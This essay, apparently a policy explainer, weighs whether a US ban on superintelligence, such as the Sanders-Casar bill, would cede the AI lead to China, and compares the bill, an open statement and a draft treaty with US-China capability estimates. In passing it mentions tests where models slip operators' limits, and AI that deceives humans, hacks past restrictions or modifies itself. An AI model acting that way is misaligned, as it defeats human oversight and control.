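# Would a ban on superintelligence hand the AI lead to China?

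## The claim and the five assumptions it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) calls it hypothetical, but also reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is coming soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. American companies build most of them, and Chinese companies build the closest competitors.

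A ban on superintelligence would make developing it illegal, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier models more capable. A country can adopt a unilateral ban, which applies at home whatever other countries do, or a reciprocal one, which takes effect or stays in effect only if named rivals accept the same limits. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the objection about China was raised the same day.

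That objection depends on the American lead. A lead in AI is the time the follower would need, moving at the leader's recent pace, to reach the leader's present capability. If the best Chinese model today is about as good as the best American model of eight months ago, the lead is eight months. If the Americans stopped, closing that gap could take more or less than eight months, because Chinese developers move at their own pace. A developer moving half as fast as the Americans recently did would need sixteen months. Its pace depends on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which Washington tries to restrict through export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. It also depends on how much the developer can borrow from other models. A developer can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by building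 on open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or modify.

### The claim in its defenders' words

President Donald Trump put the claim most briefly on September 13, 2026, when he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins." ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports his argument that winning would itself help deal with the technology's risks. Two weeks later, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he likened warnings about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. He said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and that he meant to keep it that way. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026)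 quotes his reason for not pooling efforts with Beijing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the case more fully in its statement on the Sanders-Casar bill (ITIF 2026). He argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families, whereas "many of the most dire risks remain speculative." He says safety research should continue alongside development. He also argues that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," and that a decisive Chinese lead would harm American competitiveness and security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks."

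That last clause is probably the best part of the argument. Supporters of a ban fear a machine that nobody can control, and a law that closes the American projects but leaves the Chinese ones running only changes who builds it.

The claim also draws force from the idea that losing the lead to China would be permanent, whereas countries lose technological leads fairly often and sometimes win them back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under President Biden came to worry that whoever reached AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning lasting dominance. Vice President JD Vance has raised the prospect of Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark to dispute the thinking behind it. If Vance is right about the stakes, Congress cannot try a ban for a few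 years and repeal it if things go badly, because the contest would already be over.

A milder view accepts the danger of an authoritarian winner but still leaves room to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants "some guardrails" as long as the country keeps its edge over China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on September 12 he called for companies to slow down jointly, for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. In a 2024 essay, according to Transformer, Amodei had proposed that allied countries scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. Together, these positions seem to imply that democracies may give up part of their lead for safety, provided some of it remains. A legislator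 who takes this view needs to know how large the lead is before deciding how long a slowdown can last. A permanent unilateral ban would eventually use up the entire lead.

### How the race story reached Washington

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips the following year.

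The plainest official call to race came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI its top recommendation, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

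Such connections are the basis of a long-standing charge that companies promoted the race to escape regulation and win contracts. Transformer has collected the evidence for it. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, California considered a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, and a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

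All this is a good reason to distrust an unsupported assertion from somebody with something to sell, but not to believe the opposite. Whether Helberg's remark was true depends on what Chinese companies and ministries were doing in 2024, not on his job at Palantir. People on the other side have interests too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture," meaning that he wanted rules that would hobble newer rivals, and pointed to the liability AI companies face if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also financed two of the research organizations that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy. Dismissing everyone with an interest would leave almost no sources. Knowing a speaker's interests helps in deciding which statements to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

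### The five assumptions

For a ban to hand China lasting power, all of the following have to hold.

1. The ban binds only the West. For a unilateral ban this is true by definition, at least as a matter of law. It would be false if the statute lapsed unless China adopted the same limits, or if the two countries signed an agreement with inspections good enough to catch cheating. Chip controls could also weaken it, if they were tight enough to hold Chinese developers back whether or not Beijing signed anything.

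2. China is close enough to overtake. A lead of several years would count against this. So would evidence that Chinese companies advance mainly by copying, since a leader who stops leaves nothing new to copy. Arbel and Tokson have an example that cuts both ways. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and gave away little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had mastered the same approach. China was evidently close. It was also following a route that an American company had just shown to be passable. Trump's own remarks fit this assumption badly: if the United States leads by a lot, a short pause costs it little. They make better sense as an objection to a permanent ban, which would outlast any lead.

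3. China would go on to superintelligence. Carrying on with AI in general is not enough. China would have to push past the line where the West stopped, and pay for the compute to do it. Budgets and plans that favor diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life, would count against the assumption. So would the lack of any state effort to gather compute for one very large project, or a Chinese law that drew the same line. Reassuring speeches would count for much less, because a government that meant to race would have every reason to make them. And present indifference settles only so much: Beijing could change its mind once its rival had left the field.

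4. Whoever gets there first can control superintelligence and use it. This is really two assumptions. One is that the winner avoids loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Tests in which today's models already slip their operators' limits count against it, as does the lack of any proven method for keeping much stronger systems in check. The other is that an obedient superintelligence would bring a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. Knowledge of AI leaks quickly, they argue, so the contest has no finish line, and the only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival for good. Many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, and even very advanced AI might fail to neutralize them. They do consider one route to a durable lead, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share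 of the work of building better AI and a small advantage compounds. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. Evidence that those brakes were failing would strengthen the claim considerably. There is an awkwardness for Castro here, too. If the "underlying risks" that survive an American ban include loss of control, they would fall on China's project as well, and Beijing would have gained nothing by coming first.

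5. That outcome is worse than the risks of carrying on. A legislator who grants everything so far still has two bad futures to compare. A substantial chance that an American superintelligence would escape control, or that racing toward it would start a war, counts against the claim. So would grounds for thinking that Chinese dominance would be shorter or less complete than its opponents fear. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, speaking of military AI, has said that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment, alignment being the match between an AI system's goals and human ones. Arbel and Tokson call a race to superintelligence without reliable alignment "collective suicide with extra steps." Some of this disagreement is about facts. Some of it is about how much worse extinction would be than a durable dictatorship, and no measurement will settle that.

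Because the claim needs all five assumptions, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the four together about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A defender can fairly reply that a 41 percent chance of permanent subjection to an authoritarian power would still be an excellent reason to vote against a bill. One shaky assumption is therefore not enough to reject the claim unless the doubt about it is large, or the dangers of continuing without a ban are greater than the danger of subjection.

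### One name for three prizes

The most common error in judging the claim is to treat AI, AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Castro's sentence about China refers to "advanced AI," which could mean AI in general or superintelligence. If it means AI in general, the sentence is obviously true. China will go on putting AI into factories, hospitals and weapons, and a ban confined to superintelligence would leave American companies free to do the same. But if it means superintelligence, the sentence is a forecast about an expensive and possibly uncontrollable project, and it needs its own evidence. The ambiguity is partly excusable because the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Castro's objection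 applies more directly to that pause than to the permanent ban.

People who talk about winning the AI race often mean different things. For Sacks, as quoted in Transformer, victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack," and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Their contest is over whose technology is most widely used, and a ban on superintelligence alone would barely affect it. The 2024 commission said it wanted AGI, but it defined AGI as systems that are as good as humans in every domain and also beat the sharpest human minds at every task. The second requirement describes superintelligence. The Chinese term translated as AGI means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence," so a plan in Beijing to develop it may have more to do with wide application than with matching the human mind.

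In a September executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Giella found that the order gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. When Trump says that he and Xi had a "big talk on SI," he means AI in general, so his confidence about the American lead in "SI" is not evidence about superintelligence in the usual sense. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that Congress will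 reserve the term for frontier models near or above the higher bar.

The ban's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also blur the line between AGI and superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Under the sponsors' wording, then, the ban could reach models that companies already sell. An adviser assessing this bill has to test the claim about China separately for a ban at the sponsors' lower line and for a ban on superintelligence proper, because China is much more likely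 to cross the lower line.

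## Checking whom a ban would bind

An adviser can check the first assumption, that a ban binds only the West, by reading the proposals. The relevant questions are whom each one binds, from what date, whether the duty depends on China accepting it too, and what happens if China refuses. The three most important texts are a public statement, a bill in Congress and a draft treaty. The answers differ a great deal between them, and people on both sides tend to quote one text when arguing about another.

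### A call addressed to nobody

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence." Their conditions for lifting the prohibition are a wide consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in." A draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) repeats both conditions.

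Both conditions are for ending the prohibition. The Statement sets none for starting it, and it names no country, enforcer or date. It also doesn't specify whether the consensus must include Chinese scientists, or which country's public has to agree. Someone who would accept only a treaty could sign it, and so could someone who wants Congress to act immediately.

An earlier open letter was a little more definite. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months," according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to "include all key actors," which presumably meant Chinese labs too. If the labs did not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not say whether governments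 should wait for one another.

The Statement does not specify whom the ban would bind, so the first assumption is neither true nor false of it. An opponent who accuses the signatories of wanting only the West to stop is reading something into the text, and so is a signatory who replies that the ban would of course be global.

### What the Act would do at home

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is far more specific. Sanders and Casar announced it with a short summary on September 3, 2026, and introduced the text on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). The summary and the text define superintelligence differently, which matters a lot for the argument about China.

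The summary's "match or exceed" test was close to AGI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, rather than merely match it. The text keeps a second definition, for systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Most" tasks is still a lower bar than "essentially all," but the sponsors have moved a fair way toward the usual meaning of superintelligence.

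Another part of the bill sets a lower threshold. The libertarian magazine Reason, which is hostile to the bill, reports that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, even if it is deployed only inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking past restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models already "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account,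 the bill would outlaw what the leading companies have now.

The published accounts don't quite agree on whether the bill would ban self-modifying systems. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. But the operative verbs given in Reason point to a ban, and Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with such traits, one that Casar himself pointed out to reporters. The stricter reading is safer to plan around, and the penalties are heavy enough that company lawyers would plan around it too. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and firms would face a "corporate death penalty," presumably forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

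On the stricter reading, China could gain on the United States without wanting superintelligence. American companies would have to give up any model that greatly speeds up AI research, while Chinese companies could carry on as before. The third assumption, that China would continue past the line where the West stopped, is much easier to satisfy when the line is this low.

The pause has a different test, applying to systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Stan reports that it would start at once. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call.

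"Fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending the pause, because an administration that disliked the law could leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause. The published accounts give no date by which it must end.

Casar correctly points out that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which somewhat weakens the objection about China. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute every year, so American companies could keep advancing below the 10^25 threshold, at least until one of their models showed a precursor trait.

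### What the Act would do abroad

Supporters of the Act correctly describe its aim as global. In a September 3 press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders spoke of banning uncontrollable systems "at home and around the world." Gizmodo also described the ban as global in its headline, *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

According to the sponsors' summary, the Act would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements, according to Roll Call. None of this would oblige China to do anything, and it may not oblige the president to do much either. The week the bill was introduced, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to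 control" AI. Export controls are the only item on the list that can slow Chinese developers without Beijing's consent. Washington already has some, and the summary doesn't specify how much tighter they would become.

The domestic ban does not depend on any of this. In the summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, with no condition about other countries. Accounts of the introduced text suggest the same. The two events that would end the pause, staffing the department and writing the rules, are both domestic, and neither Reason nor Roll Call mentions a clause that would delay or suspend the ban if China refused to follow. Casar told reporters that some people objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, but he did not reply that the ban would depend on one. Readers can check this in S. 5493's provisions on effective dates and termination,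 where any condition about China would have to appear.

Although the ban says "no person," American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Even if Congress did, no American prosecutor could in practice stop an engineer in Hangzhou. The ban would, however, cover some Chinese AI inside the United States. A company in Ohio that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model with a precursor trait would presumably "possess" it, and an American investor in a Chinese lab might "fund" such a model. Americans could then lose access to the best Chinese models as well as their own, while Chinese users kept access to the Chinese ones.

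The Act would stop only one country, not "the West." *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain has the same aim. But a British law would bind only Britain, and neither law would stop a company in France or Canada from building superintelligence there. A halt across the West would require several legislatures to act. Opponents are therefore correct on the narrower point that the Act is a unilateral ban, though its ambition is global.

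### The objection to acting alone, and the sponsors' answer

Some supporters of strict regulation also criticize the ban on this point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, notes that he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, and he would accept a temporary pause, even one of several years. But he calls "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." He also worries that AI capabilities are so hard to measure that authoritarian governments could "play games with the rules." He wrote this on September 3, before the bill's text was public. ITIF (2026) warned the same day that the ban would "hand China a strategic advantage."

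"Guarantee" is too strong, since the result depends on how close China is and what it would go on to build. Marcus would replace the ban with a conditional rule, borrowing wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it would give companies a standard to meet and an incentive to meet it, whereas under a permanent ban they would have to wait for an act of Congress.

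This addresses "permanent" but not "unilateral." As an American law, Aguirre's rule would restrict American developers according to the safety of their systems, but it would not restrict Chinese developers. If no company could meet the standard for ten years, American work at the frontier would stop for that long. The rule protects the lead only if safety research succeeds before the lead runs out, which nobody can guarantee. Marcus's complaint about leaving the country behind could therefore apply to his own remedy.

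Others focused first on an agreement with China. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the week's events by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards."

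The sponsors' answer only partly meets the objection. Casar acknowledged the complaint about a pause without an international agreement, but said that relying on voluntary commitments, which companies base on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry." Sanders said it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders go further if they admit they are losing control. He also urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence.

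Casar's comparison with other industries works for dangers that start and stay in the United States. Texas can inspect for health hazards without waiting for Shanghai to do the same. Likewise, if an American company's AI might break out and attack American hospitals, a domestic law reduces that danger whatever China does. The comparison fails for the danger the sponsors stress most, that a superintelligence could escape and destroy humanity, because one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would kill Americans too. An American ban can remove one source of that danger and perhaps delay it. To address the danger from other countries, the sponsors have to rely on the international clause, the weakest part of their bill.

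Sanders's office also describes the Act as holding the companies to their word, and it quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying that they would halt or delay their work if the technology outran their safeguards. But industry leaders' support can be conditional. To promote an earlier bill for a moratorium on building data centers in the United States, the office cited two leaders who had endorsed a reciprocal pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did.

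Some employees go further than their bosses and support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path. For someone who believes that, the risk of falling behind China would have to be enormous to justify continuing.

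### Casar's narrower ban

Fortune noted that the Act faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then. Casar has already turned to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, and on November 11 he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He would keep the restriction "until we have better control on the situation."

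That condition is loose and does not mention China. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger Act. According to Reason, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" occurs there only once, without a definition. The closest thing to a definition is the first precursor trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Khanna has a parallel plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would outlaw AI that improves itself, on pain of criminal punishment, until the federal government has put safeguards in place. Khanna is among the House members most openly in favor of a deal with Beijing, but the condition for lifting his ban is also domestic.

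A ban on one research method seems less restrictive than a ban on a whole class of systems, but it might still slow AI development a lot. Just before Casar's post, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If a ban removed only that contribution, Anthropic's pace would fall from twice the old rate to between one and one and a half times it, a loss of between a quarter and a half of its present speed. This is rough arithmetic from one company and one type of task, and AI may have contributed to the older pace too.

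The narrow ban would slow American companies without stopping them, so it is easier to defend than the Act in the short run. But if the United States adopted it alone, it could be riskier than the Act for the American lead over a longer period, because Chinese developers would be free to pursue the most likely route to a durable lead while American developers were not.

### An agreement that starts with China

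The third text is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the treaty as an example of how the prohibition in the 2025 Statement, which tens of thousands of people had signed, could work in practice. They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks," a higher bar than the one in the Act.

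They begin by conceding half of the opponents' case, writing that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a deal between Washington and Beijing would fail without enforcement elsewhere, because the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also caution, as opponents tend not to, that matching today's frontier is different from reaching superintelligence, and that it is unclear how long the second would take. Still, if six months is anywhere near right, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could use up the whole lead before the new department was fully staffed.

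The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty, and other powerful states could join later. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the Act's. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a company could train a model with that much computation during the Act's pause but not under the treaty. People could keep using existing AI.

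A limit on compute alone would become less effective as methods improved, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect. They would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would check how the chips were used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover operations much smaller than the giant data centers. The limits would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

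To draw in states that stayed out, members would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The team expects most governments to want to join once they understand the danger. Those that still refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would "disrupt" a project aimed at superintelligence. "Disrupt" could cover anything from a cyberattack to military force.

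The plan assumes that Washington and Beijing would together apply this pressure to a third country. If China refused to join, the coalition at the center of the treaty would not exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing today and sketch a staged route to the full agreement.

The first assumption is false for this proposal, because the treaty as designed binds China as well as the United States. Legislators who want the United States to stay ahead could still object, and the team lists the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. When every country must stop at the same limit, a follower can catch up with a leader that has already reached it. But drawing level under shared limits is very different from the lasting Chinese dominance that opponents of a ban predict.

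The table sets the three proposals against the four questions.

| | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | MIRI draft agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Nobody yet; it is a public call that names no country | People and companies within reach of American law | The states that join, led by the United States and China |
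| **From when?** | No date | The pause starts at once; published accounts mention no delay for the ban | When the coalition agrees, possibly in stages |
| **Does the duty depend on China?** | No wording on this | No, on the summary and the published accounts of the text | Yes; China is a founding member |
| **What happens if China refuses?** | No provision | The ban and pause still apply at home; Washington keeps seeking agreements and can use export controls | The treaty loses its central coalition; its sanctions are a plan for third countries |

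## Measuring the American lead and how long it would last under a ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so its downside depends partly on how far ahead the Americans are when they stop. Estimates of the American lead made in 2026 range from about two months to about nine. Much of that range comes from differences in what was measured.

### How far behind China's released models are

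On December 3, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He compared the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with publicly available proprietary models on an index maintained by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The first proprietary model to reach Kimi's score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier.

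That figure rises by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October, so the lag was at most two months when the model was first released. Raschka's method also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American lead exists only in closed models.

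The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The gap was only four months because American companies had covered the latest eight points unusually fast.

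The difference matters for a ban because a follower may be unable to repeat such rapid progress. Progress was similarly fast in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), while Fable 5.1 had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this scale too, it was three months behind by the calendar and about seven months behind at the usual pace of progress.

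Governments have an interest in the answer. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer American models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports CAISI's view that the gap is widening, but adds that the agency probably has a political agenda. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the bigger problem is that a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. In December, Kimi's score was about 8 percent below Fable 5.2's, which corresponded to the three-month gap.

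Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. The paper is too old to give a current figure, but the reason for the difference still applies: developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. They can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July with results on its own 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested the model's hacking skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it "significantly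 below" the newest frontier models.

Even for hacking, the measured gap depends on the tasks. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found two other Chinese models only four and five months behind on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, a smaller gap than in 2025. Epoch's estimate in October was six to seven months. After Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, published a guess that the general gap had shrunk to three to five months, from a range once debated at six to nine.

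A reasonable working estimate of the American lead in released models is three to eight months. MIRI's treaty team assumed six months, which is near the middle of that range.

### What test scores leave out

None of these estimates covers models that companies have built but not released. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If American companies hold their best models back for four months on average and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one, a measured lead of three months means an actual lead of six. If Chinese companies hold theirs back longer, the actual lead is shorter than the measured one. Nobody outside the companies knows which is the case. A ban could make the lead even harder to measure, since Chinese developers might publish less once they had something to hide.

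Compute is easier to count than secret models, and by that measure the American lead is much bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

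The ownership count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise the 5 percent figure to roughly 7.5 percent. Neither figure includes the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

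In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times China's compute and that this translated to a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is much smaller, so Chinese companies must be making up much of the difference in some other way. What happens to the lead under a ban depends on whether they could keep doing so.

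### What keeps the gap open and what closes it

Export controls do the most to preserve the American lead. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. American rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories can't print circuits as densely as their Taiwanese rival can. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, is currently a tighter constraint. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make in 2028, its chip output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

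This forecast is firmer than most on this subject because factories take years to build. However, it covers only China's own production, and the US government decides much of what China can buy abroad.

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is also more than three times Huawei's expected output for the year. By November 2026 US policy had turned back toward restriction. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

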